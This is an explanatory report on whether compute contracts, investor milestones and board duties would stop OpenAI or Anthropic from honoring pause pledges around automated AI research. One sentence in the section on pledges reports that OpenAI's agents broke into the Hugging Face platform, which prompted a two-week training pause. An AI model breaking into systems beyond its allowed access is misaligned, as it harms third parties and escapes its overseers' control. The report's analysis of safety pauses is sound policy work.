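# Whether investors, financing and directors' duties stop AI companies from pausing at automated AI research

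## Pause pledges and the plans to build automated AI researchers

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do AI research projects with little or no human direction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has set a target date for building one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already hands much of its engineering and research work to AI. If such a system could design and train its own successor, and the successor could do the same, researchers would call this recursive self-improvement (RSI).

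People at both companies want automated research but also fear it. It could make advanced AI cheaper and help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It could also produce models whose flaws grow from one generation to the next faster than anyone can find them. Executives at both companies have therefore made pause pledges, public statements that a company will or may slow or stop development under stated conditions.

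Meanwhile, the companies have raised money and ordered computing capacity on plans that lead to automated AI research. Suppliers hold contracts with them, investors hold rights in them, and their directors owe legal duties to stockholders. How far these contracts, rights and duties could keep a board from honoring a pledge to pause depends on their terms and on the terms of the pledges, which are covered first.

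### How close the automated researcher is

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI announced these targets together with its $1.4 trillion spending plan for compute. It described the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

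OpenAI met the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's post of 6 September, defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. The agents still needed a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

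OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target and reported "strong progress" towards it. The company describes the future researcher as working "under human supervision", so reaching the target would not by itself mean that people were no longer involved. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* put building the automated researcher first among the company's three main goals. That item also includes finding ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement process.

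Anthropic's fullest account of its own position is *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. They thought Claude still lacked judgement about what to work on, and they tried to measure this. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed a Claude model only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark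 called the stage at which agents build and train models themselves "closing the loop", and wrote that it was neither inevitable nor as far off as most institutions assume.

### Pledges that rest on a company's own judgement

OpenAI made its plainest pledge in the same September post that announced the intern. If the company finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it says it will respond, and its response may include "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI itself judges the risk and chooses the response, and the pledge does not depend on what rivals do. The company had already taken a similar step that summer, when it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

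OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, is more exact. The April 2025 edition sets a "critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the pledge depends partly on what rivals do.

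OpenAI's handling of a different capability gives some evidence of how it behaves near a critical level. In August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that a model called Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI moved work on Astra into higher-security environments, and the computing power going to it fell sharply, but the work did not stop.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to SmarterX, which produces the podcast The Artificial Intelligence Show, a doubling in the rate of AI progress crosses the policy's threshold for automated research. SmarterX also reports a cost threshold of a factor of five for models that could fully substitute for Anthropic's research staff.

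Numbers like these look more definite than "unacceptable risk", but they depend on measuring the speed of research, which Anthropic's own staff have found hard. Favaro and Clark reported that a typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When the company polled 130 research employees in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Favaro and Clark thought both figures overstated the real gain. A board that would rather not pause will therefore usually be able to cite a lower estimate. Outside scrutiny may make that harder. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company since September.

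Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a broader promise. In his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever stopped believing safe AI was possible, "we would stop". This pledge does not depend on what rivals do. It does depend on the people who run the company changing their minds, and no outsider could say with confidence when that had happened.

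Amodei's smaller steps are easier to check. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model, and that no specific incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to help improve later ones. That wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would make other companies wait 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. The difference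 between the two waits is a fair measure of how much more restraint he thinks is needed than Anthropic is ready to adopt alone.

### Pledges that wait for rivals

Favaro and Clark had made a more conditional statement in June. If systems existed for checking that AI developers had really stopped, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Those systems did not exist. Even if they had, the company could have continued without breaking a promise, because it had only said what it expected to do.

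Favaro and Clark explained what a credible pause would need. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark left all of that for later work.

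They wrote that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, because it would mostly change who was in front. Their case against pausing alone is entirely about competition and does not involve contracts or investors. That could mean the financing does not constrain the company very much. It could also mean that Anthropic had little wish to discuss the matter in an essay at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the company was preparing to sell stock to the public that month.

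In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter did not bind any company. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter matters here mainly because it puts the heads of research at competing companies on record as wanting a way to slow development that none of them controls. The signers left governments to decide who would use it and when.

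Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to commit to this. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until somebody fills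 those gaps, the proposal cannot trigger a pause at any company, including OpenAI.

One explanation for making restraint depend on rivals is that the companies may face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. Altman and Brockman offered some evidence for this explanation when they said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else, which is some evidence against it.

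### What a company stops when it pauses

"Pause" can mean at least three different acts, which cost different amounts. In a training pause, a company stops training more capable models but keeps earning money from its existing products. It loses time against its rivals and may still owe money for computing capacity it had planned to use. How much of that capacity sits idle depends on how broad the pause is. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August 2026, the share of chips going to training work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A pause on all frontier training would leave less other work for the chips.

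A release pause comes later, when the company has finished a model and holds it back from customers. By then it has spent the training money, and the model earns nothing until it is released. The company can still use the model internally, which may be the more dangerous use if the worry is automated research. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses that gap by restricting how the company uses a new model internally.

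Withdrawal means taking a model off the market after customers have started to rely on it. It reduces existing revenue and may break the company's promises to those customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The government forced that decision, so it is weak evidence of whether a board would choose the same thing freely.

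Most pledges are vague about which of these acts they mean. OpenAI's September wording, "development or deployment", is broad enough to cover all of them. Favaro and Clark wrote about pausing frontier development, which suggests they meant training. Amodei's six-week delay is a mild training pause, because Anthropic postponed a run it had not yet begun.

### The obligations on the other side

Five kinds of obligation could pull against a pause:

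- Supply contracts commit a company to pay for chips, data centers or rented computing capacity, in some cases whether or not it uses them.
- Investment agreements may release money, or change an investor's rights, only when the company reaches a milestone.
- Directors' duties require the people on the board to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its stockholders.
- Control rights determine who can appoint or remove those directors, or overrule them.
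- Disclosure law makes a company answerable for misleading investors about its plans and risks, including any plan to stop.

Investors, financing and directors' duties are often grouped together as "investor pressure", which hides how differently they work. An obligation may forbid a pause, so that a court could order the company to continue or hold its directors liable for stopping. It may instead leave the company free to pause but make pausing expensive, or it may change who decides whether to pause.

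A contract to pay for reserved computing capacity need not mention training. The company could stop every training run and still comply, as long as it kept paying. How much money it would lose depends on how long the pause lasts and whether it can resell the capacity or use it for other work. An investor's right to replace directors doesn't forbid a pause or cost the company anything on the day one begins, but it may matter more than the computing bill. Altman, Brockman and Amodei all wrote their pledges as statements about what "we" will do, and control rights determine who will be running the company when the time comes to keep them.

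## Compute contracts and what is owed during a pause

AI companies rent most of their computing power and have to order it years before they use it. Suppliers will not build a data center costing billions of dollars until they know that somebody will pay for it, so AI companies make compute commitments, which are promises to buy or rent capacity in the future. Some commitments only record a plan, but others are binding contracts, under which a company can still owe money after it decides to stop training.

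### From reservation to payment

A large commitment usually begins when the AI company reserves computing capacity, measured in dollars or gigawatts of power, for a term of years. The supplier then builds or leases the data center and orders the chips. It seldom has enough cash for this, so it borrows, and its lenders count on the AI company's payments for repayment. The supplier delivers the capacity in blocks, called tranches, as sections of the site open, and the AI company normally starts paying for each tranche when it arrives.

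Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes one of these arrangements, in which Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrowed from investors, bought the equipment and leased it to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The investors committed $34.5 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom supports $30 billion of that, which lowered the interest rate. All of these parties need Anthropic to pay the rent, but none of them needs it to train anything.

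The strictest contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The term comes from industries such as natural gas. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a US appeals court explained that the gas producer carries the risk of producing the gas and the buyer carries the risk that demand falls. In a take-or-pay compute contract, the supplier has to deliver working chips, and the AI company has to pay even if it has no use for them, including when it has decided to stop training.

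Other promises are less binding. An option lets the buyer take more capacity but does not oblige it to. A contract for "up to" some amount sets a ceiling, and the guaranteed minimum may be much lower. A letter of intent or a term sheet records a plan before the parties have agreed on final terms, and either side can usually still withdraw. Headline totals often include all of these at face value.

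### What OpenAI has promised

Altman's late-2025 figure of about $1.4 trillion over eight years was a mixed total of this kind. More recently, a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared this with the $600 billion figure OpenAI had given investors in February, and warned that the two may not cover the same things. Both are planned spending, so neither shows how much OpenAI would owe if it changed its plans.

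OpenAI's signed contracts come to less. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's count from suppliers' filings and company announcements, puts them at $730.4 billion. For $688 billion of that, the documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel. The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler's figures for OpenAI's deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, reported in 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026), add up to the same $688 billion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these three suppliers, OpenAI's largest, could make it pay for idle chips.

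OpenAI's deals with the chipmakers Broadcom and AMD are even harder to price, because the companies announced them in gigawatts. Broadcom and OpenAI had signed only a term sheet for the rack deployment when they announced their plan in October 2025. AMD's agreement, from the same month, also gives OpenAI rights to AMD shares as OpenAI deploys the chips. OpenAI also rents AMD chips through other firms. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a six-year contract in November for 457 megawatts of these chips.

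### What Anthropic has promised

Much more is known about Anthropic's contracts, because Anthropic had to describe them to sell shares to the public. Parekh counted roughly $800 billion of commitments in its October filing. The total had risen to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, in the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

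Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft under take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", and if it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. However, it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered.

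Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are easier to leave. They could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. A further $451.2 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total is for leases that had not started by the end of September. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord getting permits or financing. Anthropic would therefore have to pay less than the full $900.9 billion if it tried to end its contracts now.

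| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300bn | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | About $250bn | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI and Amazon | About $138bn | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn | Signed; a ceiling, partly cancelable |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Term sheet when announced |
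| OpenAI and AMD | 6 gigawatts | Supply agreement; no price announced |
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3bn | Take-or-pay to July 2033 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0bn | Take-or-pay to April 2036 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Take-or-pay to mid-2033; undelivered tranches cancelable |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Cancelable on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
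| Anthropic, TPU leases through Broadcom | About $161bn | Five-year leases |
| Anthropic, further TPUs for 2028–2031 | $125bn–$150bn | Estimate; depends on delivery and deployment |

### The Nvidia backstop

A backstop is a third party's promise to cover a payment or a loss if the company at the center of a deal fails. The largest one in AI is for a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing for OpenAI. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) explained that lenders were therefore looking to the credit of the chipmaker Nvidia instead.

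In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of the financing, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. In mid-August the newspaper reported that Nvidia had cut the figure to under $120 billion and would at first back only half of the campus, because its investors were worried about the risk. Days later the companies signed a deal in which OpenAI leased the full 10 gigawatts for 20 years and Nvidia supported the financing of the first five, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

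Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the signed guarantee covers the value of the data centers, up to $105 billion, and not OpenAI's rent. In this type of guarantee, the guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least an agreed amount. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would lose the rent first and look for another tenant or a buyer. Nvidia would pay, up to the ceiling, if the buildings turned out to be worth less than the agreed amount. Any further loss would fall on SB Energy, its owners and its lenders. OpenAI would still owe the rent, because Nvidia's promise to another party does not cancel OpenAI's debt.

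The backstop will matter more in a few years because Nvidia's exposure grows as SB Energy builds, and the first phase is due in 2028. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

### What a supplier can do when a buyer stops paying

If a company stops training and also stops paying its compute suppliers, the consequences depend on each contract, but American law gives suppliers a fairly standard set of remedies.

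The supplier can sue for damages, which aim to put it where it would have been if the buyer had paid. Courts usually subtract the costs the supplier avoided and whatever it earned, or reasonably could have earned, by renting the capacity to someone else. A take-or-pay buyer may not get the deduction for rental income. Many courts treat paying without taking as one of two permitted ways to perform the contract, so the supplier can claim the price as a debt and does not have to look for another customer.

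The supplier can also terminate the contract and cut off service, normally after a warning and some time to pay. This could hurt an AI company more than the damages would, because the cloud providers that rent it research capacity also run the models its customers use. If it stopped paying for idle training capacity, it could lose the machines that earn its revenue.

Many financing contracts contain an acceleration clause, under which a default makes all the remaining payments due at once. Courts enforce these clauses if the amount due is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it works as a punishment. Lenders often add cross-default clauses, so that a missed payment to a supplier counts as a default on their loans as well.

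If the supplier or its lender owns the equipment or holds it as collateral, it can take the equipment back, lease or sell it, and claim any shortfall from the original buyer. Suppliers that also owe the AI company money may be able to recover their debts faster through set-off, which means deducting what they are owed from what they pay. According to Zinner, Amazon can choose to recover $6.2 billion of old loans this way when they mature, by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements.

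A court would almost never order the company to resume training. Judges rarely order anyone to do long, complicated work that they would have to supervise, and a supplier that receives its money loses nothing from the pause. In terms of the three possible effects of an obligation, a compute contract makes a pause costly but does not forbid it.

Some suppliers would also have reason to negotiate before they sued. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the AI companies' largest commitments to suppliers with those suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments were 3,133 times annual revenue for the data center firm Nscale and 2,057 times for SB Energy, but 9.9 times for Oracle. A supplier that depends so heavily on one customer could ruin itself by bankrupting that customer. Moerdler likewise thought that the large cloud providers faced little near-term risk from OpenAI's contracts,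 and that specialized computing firms with expensive debt were more exposed, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026).

### Whether a pause excuses payment

Force majeure clauses excuse a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from doing what it promised. A pause that a board chooses is very unlikely to qualify, because the board controls the decision and the pause does not prevent the company from paying, which is all the contract requires. New York's highest court held in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987) that these clauses ordinarily cover only the events they specifically name.

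Courts can also excuse performance under the doctrine of impracticability, even when no clause in the contract does. The doctrine requires an event that both sides had assumed would not happen and that the party asking for relief did not cause. A company with a published pause pledge would struggle to show that it had never expected to pause. Its best argument might be that the event was the discovery of a dangerous model, which it had not chosen, but that discovery would not prevent it from paying its cloud bill.

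A government order is different because the company does not choose it. In *International Minerals & Chemical v. Llano* (1985), a US appeals court excused a potash producer from a take-or-pay bill for natural gas after state pollution rules led it to change its process and use less gas. The contract had a clause adjusting the bill if the buyer could not take gas for reasons beyond its control. An AI company with a similar clause could make the same kind of argument if a government forbade it to train.

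Even then, whether the company still owed payment would depend on what the government had ordered. A ban on training large models would leave the company able to pay for capacity and use it for other things. An order that stopped a supplier from delivering chips or running a data center would help the company much more, since a buyer normally owes nothing for capacity it never receives. An order limiting who may use a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would reduce revenue but probably not what the company owed. Under many contracts, force majeure also doesn't excuse payment. And if the company had privately asked for the order, the supplier could argue that the event was within the company's control.

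The companies could remove much of this uncertainty by negotiating a right to defer capacity during a safety pause, presumably for a fee. The exits Anthropic has disclosed from its three big cloud contracts do not include such a right.

### A six-month pause in numbers

$1.4 trillion spread evenly over eight years is $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, according to investors' figures reported by 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Four quarters of revenue at that level would total $26.8 billion, less than a sixth of the $175 billion.

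That comparison makes OpenAI's immediate position look worse than it is, because the payments start small and grow. Moerdler estimates that OpenAI's known contracts will cost $614 billion up to 2030 and peak at $184 billion a year in 2031, if every project runs to plan. OpenAI's revenue is also growing, and was approaching $50 billion a year by the end of September, according to the Financial Times report that Cape Fear Advisors cited.

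Anthropic is in a stronger position. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, most of them suppliers. The total is about $249.5 billion, before fees and ignoring whatever it has earned or spent since September.

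Suppose each company now pauses for six months and cannot cancel, resell or renegotiate any of its capacity. Anthropic pays half of the $70.7 billion due over the year, or about $35.4 billion. Its other costs continue at their third-quarter rate, about $11.3 billion over six months, excluding a one-off $2.0 billion charge for donations. OpenAI keeps spending at its second-quarter rate, about $38.0 billion over six months. Assume also that a company's revenue stays flat in a training pause, falls by a fifth in a release pause as customers move to rivals with newer models, and falls by half if it withdraws its newest models. These percentages are illustrative, and the true losses would depend on how good the rivals' models were.

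| Action for six months | Revenue | Anthropic's shortfall | OpenAI's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Unchanged | $12.8bn | $24.6bn |
| Release pause | Down 20% | $19.5bn | $27.3bn |
| Withdrawal of the newest models | Down 50% | $29.7bn | $31.3bn |
| Withdrawal of every model | None | $46.7bn | $38.0bn |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's is based on payments due over the coming year, while OpenAI's is based on last spring's spending, including non-cash costs such as employee stock. The table also leaves out refunds and customer claims that could follow a withdrawal. Anthropic still had about $10.8 billion of contracted service to provide in June, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

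Anthropic could afford any of these. Even if it took every model off the market for six months, it would use less than a fifth of its money. It could also postpone some bills. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom covers Anthropic's chip rent under notes worth up to $42 billion. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt. If the interest compounds once a year, $10 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $15.4 billion.

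OpenAI would run a large loss with or without a training pause, so the pause would add little to the total. The company depends on new investment. The July presentation projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it brought in between 2026 and the end of 2030. It has found investors so far. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a smaller round in November. The amount OpenAI has left from these rounds is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many months it could last without another one.

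A six-month training pause will cost more later because Anthropic's payments are due to rise. They average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, up from $70.7 billion in the previous year. If revenue and other costs stayed the same, the shortfall from a six-month pause in 2028 would be about $36 billion, nearly three times the figure in the table. OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher in March 2028. If a company needs to pause then, its contracts will be a heavier burden than they are today.

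### Whether the contracts depend on automated research

Under the disclosed terms, Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers the same amount whether it uses the chips to build its next model, serve customers or run safety tests. Its contractual commitments therefore don't depend on automated research, though the business case for making them might.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan, with Anthropic warning that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Kahn reported that Anthropic also told investors it must grow its customer base and expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments. OpenAI's plan needs even more growth. Its July presentation shows revenue rising from about $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030, which seems hard to achieve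 with the models it has now.

Anthropic, however, could pay for its compute nearly to the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and its other costs did not change. Through the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion and owe about $548 billion, including the $451.6 billion of commitments. The $260 billion gap is only slightly more than the money it had after its share sale. The assumption that revenue would hold up for four years while rivals improved is weak. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

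Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic orders capacity for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. He said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts described here, so it is evidence of his method but doesn't settle whether the company's current total commitments still follow it.

A paused company would also have other uses for its chips. When OpenAI cut back work on Astra in August, most of the freed capacity went to other models. Safety work can use some as well. According to 刘's report, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

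Serving customers is the most profitable use of the computing capacity a pause would free, but there may not be enough customers to use it all. Zinner's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and research computing at $9.7 billion. The research figure is more than Zinner's whole total, so it probably includes other research costs. Either way, research took more capacity than customers did, and sales would have to grow several times over to use what research left idle.

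In the short run, though, Anthropic didn't have enough capacity. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term rentals, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. If a training pause let it move customers onto capacity it already had, it could drop some of those rentals. It could also give SpaceXAI notice once the initial periods end. With all the capacity delivered, those contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month, so leaving after 90 days would save about $9.3 billion over a six-month pause. That would cover most of the $12.8 billion shortfall, if the $70.7 billion includes those payments in full. Anthropic might then have trouble getting the chips back when the pause ended.

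Renting out spare capacity could bring in more, if the contracts allow it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in another *Adding It Up* essay, found that buyers were paying about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year ones. At those prices, a company with long-term contracts could rent out chips it had stopped using at a profit.

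Those prices depend on other companies wanting chips. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped training together, they would all have spare capacity, and the short-term price would probably collapse. Idle capacity would therefore be hardest to sell in the kind of pause described by Favaro and Clark's conditional pledge, under which Anthropic would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Each company might lose more money on its compute contracts in a joint pause than if it paused alone, although it would fall less far behind its rivals.

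The larger financial danger for either company is that investors lose confidence in its growth. A pause of a few weeks has not had that effect so far. OpenAI was reported to be raising money at a higher valuation within months of stopping some of its training. A pause with no end date would be harder to justify to investors. It could also cut off money they have already promised, because some of it depends on targets. Google, for example, can defer part of its financing if Anthropic's revenue falls short.

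## Investment agreements that release money or rights at milestones

Investors usually pay a young company part of the money they have promised up front and make the rest depend on a date, a stock market listing or a technical achievement. If a pause delays the listing or achievement, the money may come late or not at all, even though the company has broken no promise.

### How investors attach money to events

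The simplest arrangement is to invest in instalments, each paid at a closing, when the investor sends money and the company issues shares. Normally, the investor has to pay only if the company's statements about itself are still true, it has kept its other promises, and it is not bankrupt. Many agreements also let the investor refuse if the business has suffered a "material adverse effect", meaning serious and lasting harm. Delaware judges seldom find one. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the state's Court of Chancery let a buyer out of a merger, but by then the target's earnings had been falling for a year. A training pause of a few weeks would fall far short of that, but indefinitely withdrawing a company's main products might not.

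A convertible note starts as a loan and turns into shares when a stated event happens. Until then the company owes the money, and the lender, unlike a stockholder, can demand repayment. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through such notes, and some of them became nonvoting preferred stock in early 2026, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). At the end of March, Amazon valued the stock at $32.0 billion and the remaining notes at $42.2 billion. Notes don't carry votes either, so Amazon had no stockholder vote to use against a pause, even though its holdings were worth about $74 billion.

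A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it may vest (become usable) in steps. A consent right lets an investor block particular decisions, typically a sale of the company or an issue of shares that rank above the investor's. A consent right over research would be unusual. Outsiders cannot rule one out at OpenAI, because the company has an investor rights agreement and a separate investment letter with Amazon, and Amazon published neither when it announced its investment.

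An investor can sue a company that promised to reach a milestone and stopped trying, but has no claim if the milestone was only a condition of the next payment. In that case, the investor just doesn't have to make the payment.

### Money that waited for a restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. The New York Times reported that the company had two years to become a for-profit business, or the investment would become debt. OpenAI has not published the agreement, so these terms come from press reports. If the money had become debt, a later pause would have been riskier, because OpenAI would have had creditors to repay while its growth slowed.

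SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the main terms of an investment of up to $40 billion in two closings. The first was for $10 billion. The second was for up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a recapitalization by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026. The recapitalization meant replacing OpenAI's unusual system for dividing profits. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank could have cut the total to $20 billion.

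OpenAI finished its restructuring that October. SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors had put in $11 billion, which brought the total to $41 billion, as TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands* reported.

A pause would not have affected either condition. OpenAI could have stopped every training run in 2025 and still collected the money, as long as it changed its legal form. But in both deals, investors used the timing of payments to get a change in how a company was organized. The effect of the deadlines is hard to judge because OpenAI's leaders also wanted the restructuring.

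SoftBank's next investment had simpler terms. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, subject to "customary closing conditions", which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13% (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank reported a $10 billion payment on 1 July and scheduled the last $10 billion for 1 October (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). It has disclosed no research milestone for these payments, so a training pause would affect them only if it kept a closing condition from being met. The full text of those conditions is not public.

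SoftBank borrowed the entire July instalment from banks. An investor that must repay lenders may be less patient about a long pause than one would expect from its contract with OpenAI.

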